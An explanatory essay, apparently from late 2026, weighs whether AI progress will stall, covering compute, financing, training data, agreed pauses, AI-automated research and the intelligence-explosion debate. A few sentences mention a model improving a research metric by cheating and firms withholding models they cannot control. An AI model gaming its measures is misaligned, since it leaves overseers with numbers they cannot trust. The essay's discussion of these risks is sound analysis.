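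Not all companies have followed Epoch AI's trend line. Had training compute grown fourfold a year since GPT-4, runs would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ operations by late 2026, but Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ for most of that year's Claude models. It would have to increase compute nearly sevenfold every year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030. However, Epoch was forecasting what would be possible, not what companies would choose to do. Anthropic stayed at the frontier with much smaller runs because its methods improved.

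More efficient methods are also the main reason a shortage of chips would probably slow improvement without ending it. Raffel cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a year of better methods would help a company with a fixed supply of chips as much as having 2.8 times as many chips. But researchers need compute to find better methods, so a shortage could slow the gains in efficiency too.

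### Money

AI developers may run out of money for training before they run out of electricity. Raffel uses leaked financial documents to put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion, and estimates that the cost of training a model grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a $10 billion bill would reach $1.25 trillion in three years. Few investors would pay that much without very large profits from the earlier spending.

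Much of the money is already borrowed. In November 2026, Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's chips. Trouble at one firm can then quickly spread to its suppliers and lenders. The Bank also thought share prices looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

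The AI100 panel found no such profits yet in companies' returns, and wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way". The standard reply is that better models will pay for the chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run, does the work of an office worker, and could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. Its owner could spend the profit on more chips.

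That would solve the money problem if models could replace whole workers, but in 2026 they mostly do parts of jobs. Competition would also push the price of models' work towards the cost of running the chip, leaving less to reinvest. A shortage of money therefore looks like the most likely cause of a sudden slowdown, because lenders can change their minds in weeks. Such a slowdown would not mean the technology had reached a limit. Existing data centres would keep running, perhaps under new owners.

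### The supply of text

In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted in *Will We Run Out of Data?* that language model developers would run out of high-quality human-written text, such as books, news and scientific papers, probably before 2026, and of lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

They revised the forecast in 2024. Developers had learned to filter ordinary web pages well enough to train good models on them, and could train on the same text several times with little loss of benefit. They now estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

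The compute needed to use up that stock of text depends on the size of the model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which takes about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. At the smaller Olmo 3 model's ratio of 850 tokens per parameter, a run of only about 6 × 10²⁶ operations would use up the same text. Companies that train small models on many tokens per parameter will therefore run out of text much sooner.

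By this rough measure, public text had not run out by late 2026. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 120 trillion tokens even at Olmo's ratio. The first forecast's deadline has also passed, and loss has kept falling at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Good text in particular fields may still be scarce. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reportedly suffered from a shortage of code, which a company cannot fix by adding text on unrelated subjects.

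Synthetic data is the usual remedy, but unfiltered text from one model teaches the next one little that it could not have learned from the original sources. Selecting the good parts makes the text more useful. If a model solves a hard problem on 2% of its tries, a developer can have it try 100 times, keep the answers that a program confirms, and expect about two correct solutions that may not exist anywhere on the web. This works well in mathematics and programming. In law or management, where no program can check an answer, the developer needs experts or another model to judge the text, and their mistakes end up in the training data.

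Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that public collections of training text have improved mostly through better filtering and better ways of generating synthetic data. Machine-learning researchers do this work without being experts in the text's subject matter, so AI might be able to take it over. If Patel is right, the supply of good data depends partly on research, not only on how much people write. But Patel's evidence comes from very small models.

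### Limits that companies choose

Models could also stop improving because their developers agree to stop. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record largely to argue for common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for coordination to slow the development of frontier models. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman as saying that companies had already agreed, under the White House Accords, to set safety standards, and that a discussion of perplexity could further those goals.

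Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which no company trains a model with a lower loss than today's for at least a few months. They support it, but expect three difficulties:

- Researchers would keep finding better training methods that nobody was allowed to use. If the limit were lifted or a company broke it, the backlog could produce very rapid progress. Someone could also leak or steal the methods.
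- Post-training would continue. Larsen and colleagues think that existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still smarter systems despite the limit.
- Someone would have to check for cheating, and Pachocki does not say who.

OpenAI's history suggests that such a backlog is a danger. If gw is right that a backlog caused most of the rapid fall in loss in 2026, a self-imposed plateau could end just as abruptly. Larsen and colleagues therefore also want to limit research into better pretraining methods, though this would be much harder to enforce than a limit on finished models.

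### AI that does AI research

The main argument against an approaching plateau is that AI will take over more of the research. Pachocki thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive in an "avalanche" as soon as 2027, as advances in mathematics recently have. He also expects further transformative abilities when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news.

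OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. At the fast rate METR measured for that year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about 2.5 months and 0.68 in about 4. At its average rate since GPT-4, it would take about 8 and 13 months, and at the slow rate of 2022 to 2025, about 17 and 28. So OpenAI could enter Pachocki's range in 2027 without an avalanche. It is hard to predict whether anything remarkable would happen there, because nobody foresaw which abilities would appear at earlier levels of loss.

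Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is the most detailed attempt to measure how much research AI already does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic took about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 types. Claude then investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully autonomous). At level 4, the AI does most of the task from a general instruction and a person only supervises.

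In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with Claude, but none of it reached level 5. The rise is large, but it would be more convincing if people had checked a sample of Claude's ratings of itself.

How much agents speed up research also depends on more than the share of the work they lead. If 26% of the work took no human time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Supervising the agents reduces that gain, but they can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, which the calculation leaves out.

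In reply to Anthropic's chart, Narayanan argued that delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process and making faster progress are four different things. He pointed to programming, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are much better off. He expects AI to take over anything people can specify as a task, and people to keep doing the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He also argues that individual scientists have been getting more productive for years while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He adds that researchers who all use the same models may end up with the same ideas.

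METR was more optimistic about Anthropic, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration there. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

But training a finished model is only one use of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had good reason to give them more compute for experiments as well. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

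software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI. Doubling it without adding compute makes progress only 1.46 times as fast, because the extra researchers have to share the same chips. Ten times the labour makes it 3.5 times as fast. After allowing for growth in research compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. He infers that growth from Anthropic's incentives, so his figure isn't a measurement either. But under the formula, a shortage of chips would still limit progress at a company with many AI researchers.

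### Naam's case against a runaway loop

In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI would build a better successor faster than the last one did (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). The day before Stan's report, the futurist Ramez Naam published a sceptical reply, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026).

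Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and that it is superhuman in some narrow fields. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's internal data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process.
2. Each further gain in AI ability speeds up research by less than the one before.
3. Ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the same pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.
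4. There was no sign yet that progress was running away.
5. Put together, these make the feedback loop 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself.

In a simplified version of the loop, suppose a model improves by 10 points and then helps produce its successor without additional people or chips. If the loop is 5 times too weak to sustain improvement, the successor gains 2 points, the next model 0.4 and the one after that 0.08, and the total gain levels off at about 12.5 points. If the loop were 5 times as strong, every generation would gain 10 points, and if it were stronger still, the gains would grow.

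The fourth step has held up worst. OpenAI's loss record and METR's assessment of Anthropic came out within two months, and both show faster progress. They don't settle the dispute, because a backlog of old research may explain much of OpenAI's acceleration, and more research compute may explain much of Anthropic's. Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress was getting more expensive. The rising price fits Naam's third step quite well.

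Dwarkesh Patel has given the most direct reply to the first step. In mathematics, AI went from failing at four-digit sums to solving famous problems within about three years, so its weakness at research in September 2026 may be a poor guide to its ability in 2028. Patel argues that AI research, like mathematics, is easy to check. Loss on held-out text measures exactly how well a pretraining method works, and a developer can also test how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. A better learning method would also help with nearly everything, as the Transformer did after being invented for translation.

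Patel quotes Cindy Wu's objection that choosing the measure is most of the work. Researchers have to turn a vague aim into a number that a model cannot improve by cheating. The doubts about loss as a measure support Wu's objection, since OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Experiments on large models also take months, while a computer can check a proof much faster. Patel's comparison with mathematics therefore works better for small, quick experiments than for deciding what to try in the next big training run.

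One theoretical paper challenges Naam's argument about diminishing returns, and another partly supports it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from past data that feedback could outweigh diminishing returns once AI automates the whole research process. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that truly runaway growth is harder to reach than such economic models suggest, because each round of improvement takes time. If every new model needs four months of training, there can be only three generations a year, however much each one improves on the last. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but ability would not approach infinity at a particular date unless the time per generation shrank rapidly towards zero.

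Naam expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of almost any other technology, although his argument is sometimes taken as a prediction of a plateau. A loop that cannot sustain itself still adds to what people, chips and money achieve. Only the third step of his argument bears on a plateau. If companies need exponentially growing resources to keep up the pace, and those resources stop growing, AI-led research would have to become much more effective to make up the difference.

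### What forecasters say about a stall

Few forecasts treat a stall as the most likely outcome, but official ones consider it plausible. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) set out four scenarios it considered plausible, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The International AI Safety Report 2026 similarly said that progress by 2030 could slow or plateau (perhaps because of shortages of data or energy), continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI began to accelerate research.

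Both appeared early in the year, before most of the fall in OpenAI's loss, and neither gives the odds of a stall. Scenarios are useful for planning, but a government deciding how much to spend preparing for a stall would also want to know whether the chance of one is 2% or 30%.

Few surveys cover whether models will stop improving. In a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of the researchers who answered thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. A researcher could give that answer and still expect models to improve every year until 2040. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's researchers in 2027, but their forecast excludes deliberate slowdowns, one of the likelier causes of a stall.

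A complete stop within the next year or two seems unlikely, because compute, data and ideas can partly replace one another. A company short of text can generate more in fields where answers can be checked, and one short of chips can look for more efficient methods. A financial crisis or a binding agreement would threaten progress more than any single shortage, since either could cut several inputs at once. A slowdown is much easier to imagine, because it would take only a few years without rapid budget growth.

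### If models stopped improving today

Raffel compares the possibility that no company ever trains a model more capable than those of December 2026 to the history of airliners. Airliners became faster and larger for decades until the Boeing 747. Boeing began developing the 747 around 1965 as a secondary project while it concentrated on a supersonic airliner. Supersonic flight proved too expensive and too loud, and airliners today still largely resemble the 747. Engineers knew how to build faster planes, but halving the length of a transatlantic flight was not worth the cost.

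The number of people who fly each year has nonetheless grown more than tenfold since 1970. Flying changed the world more after airliner speeds levelled off than it had before, because it became cheaper and many more people could use it.

The airliner comparison is weaker as an explanation of why progress would stop. A faster airliner only gets the same passengers to the same city a few hours sooner, but a more capable model can do jobs that its predecessor could not do at all. Raffel asks whether anyone who wants a taco recipe needs a model that can settle an Erdős conjecture. Most users don't, but a drug company or an intelligence agency may pay a great deal for the best model. The market could split, with most people using cheap models that hardly change while a few customers pay for further progress.

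Prices would probably keep falling for some time. If they kept falling five- to tenfold a year, the rate Epoch AI has estimated, a task that costs $100 today would cost between $1 and $4 in two years. But much of the fall has come from research that also produces better models. Prices would fall quickly if companies chose to stop at some limit and moved their researchers to efficiency, and more slowly if the field had run out of ideas. In either case, competition would push prices down, because rivals would catch up with a leader that had stopped improving.

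Better software around the models could also add a lot, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Raffel gives an example from ordinary programming. Simon Willison asked Claude Fable to fix a small fault in an app's interface, and the model built an entire system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with a ready-made screenshot tool would have done the job better.

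Some improvement would reach the public even if research stopped, because companies have unreleased models. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model was about seven points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on the company's capability index. At the companies' recent pace, that lead is only a few months of progress. A company might also never release a model that it cannot control well enough.

A model that has stopped improving could also keep making discoveries. Mathematicians have thousands of open problems that nobody has yet given to the best models, and a lower price would allow many more attempts at each one. Some of the discoveries might be about AI itself, and those could end the plateau.

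People disagree most about how much office work would change. In May 2025, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, told Patel on his podcast that companies could automate white-collar work within about five years even if progress in the underlying methods stalled. They thought the work was valuable enough, and data on it easy enough to collect, for companies to train models on one job after another. In this scenario, models' general ability would plateau but they would keep getting better at specific tasks, so they would not quite have stopped improving.

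Patel disagreed the following month, in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*. He estimated that if progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because models do not learn from their work as employees do. A newly hired assistant may be less useful than a model on the first day but far better after six months of corrections. In November 2026, Patel still thought this weakness limited how productive models are, and said that GPT-6 could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but could not be his video editor.

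*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that paying doctors and other experts to write questions and model answers resembles the expert systems of earlier decades, in which experts helped program their reasoning directly into software. If models need such careful examples for each skill, they may still lack the ability to learn that an artificial general intelligence would need. That is a good argument against expecting general ability from this method, but a weaker one against Douglas and Bricken, whose plan did not require general ability.

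Their plan would be hard to apply to work that nobody can turn into examples. A company can collect thousands of invoices and check whether a model processed them correctly. It is much harder to collect examples of noticing that a client is unhappy or knowing which colleague to ask, and Narayanan expects people to keep those parts of a job. The five-year prediction from May 2025 runs to 2030, so it is too early to say that it has failed, but agents' low success rate on freelance projects in 2026 suggests that they still could not do a great deal of work.

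A plateau would be harder on AI companies than on their customers. Investors have paid for growth that assumes better models, and if rivals could catch up with the leading company within a year, it would struggle to charge high prices. Some data centres might never earn back their cost. Customers would gain a tool that stays the same long enough for them to learn its faults, which they have lacked since 2022. A hospital or a court could spend two years testing a model, and it would still be the best one available.
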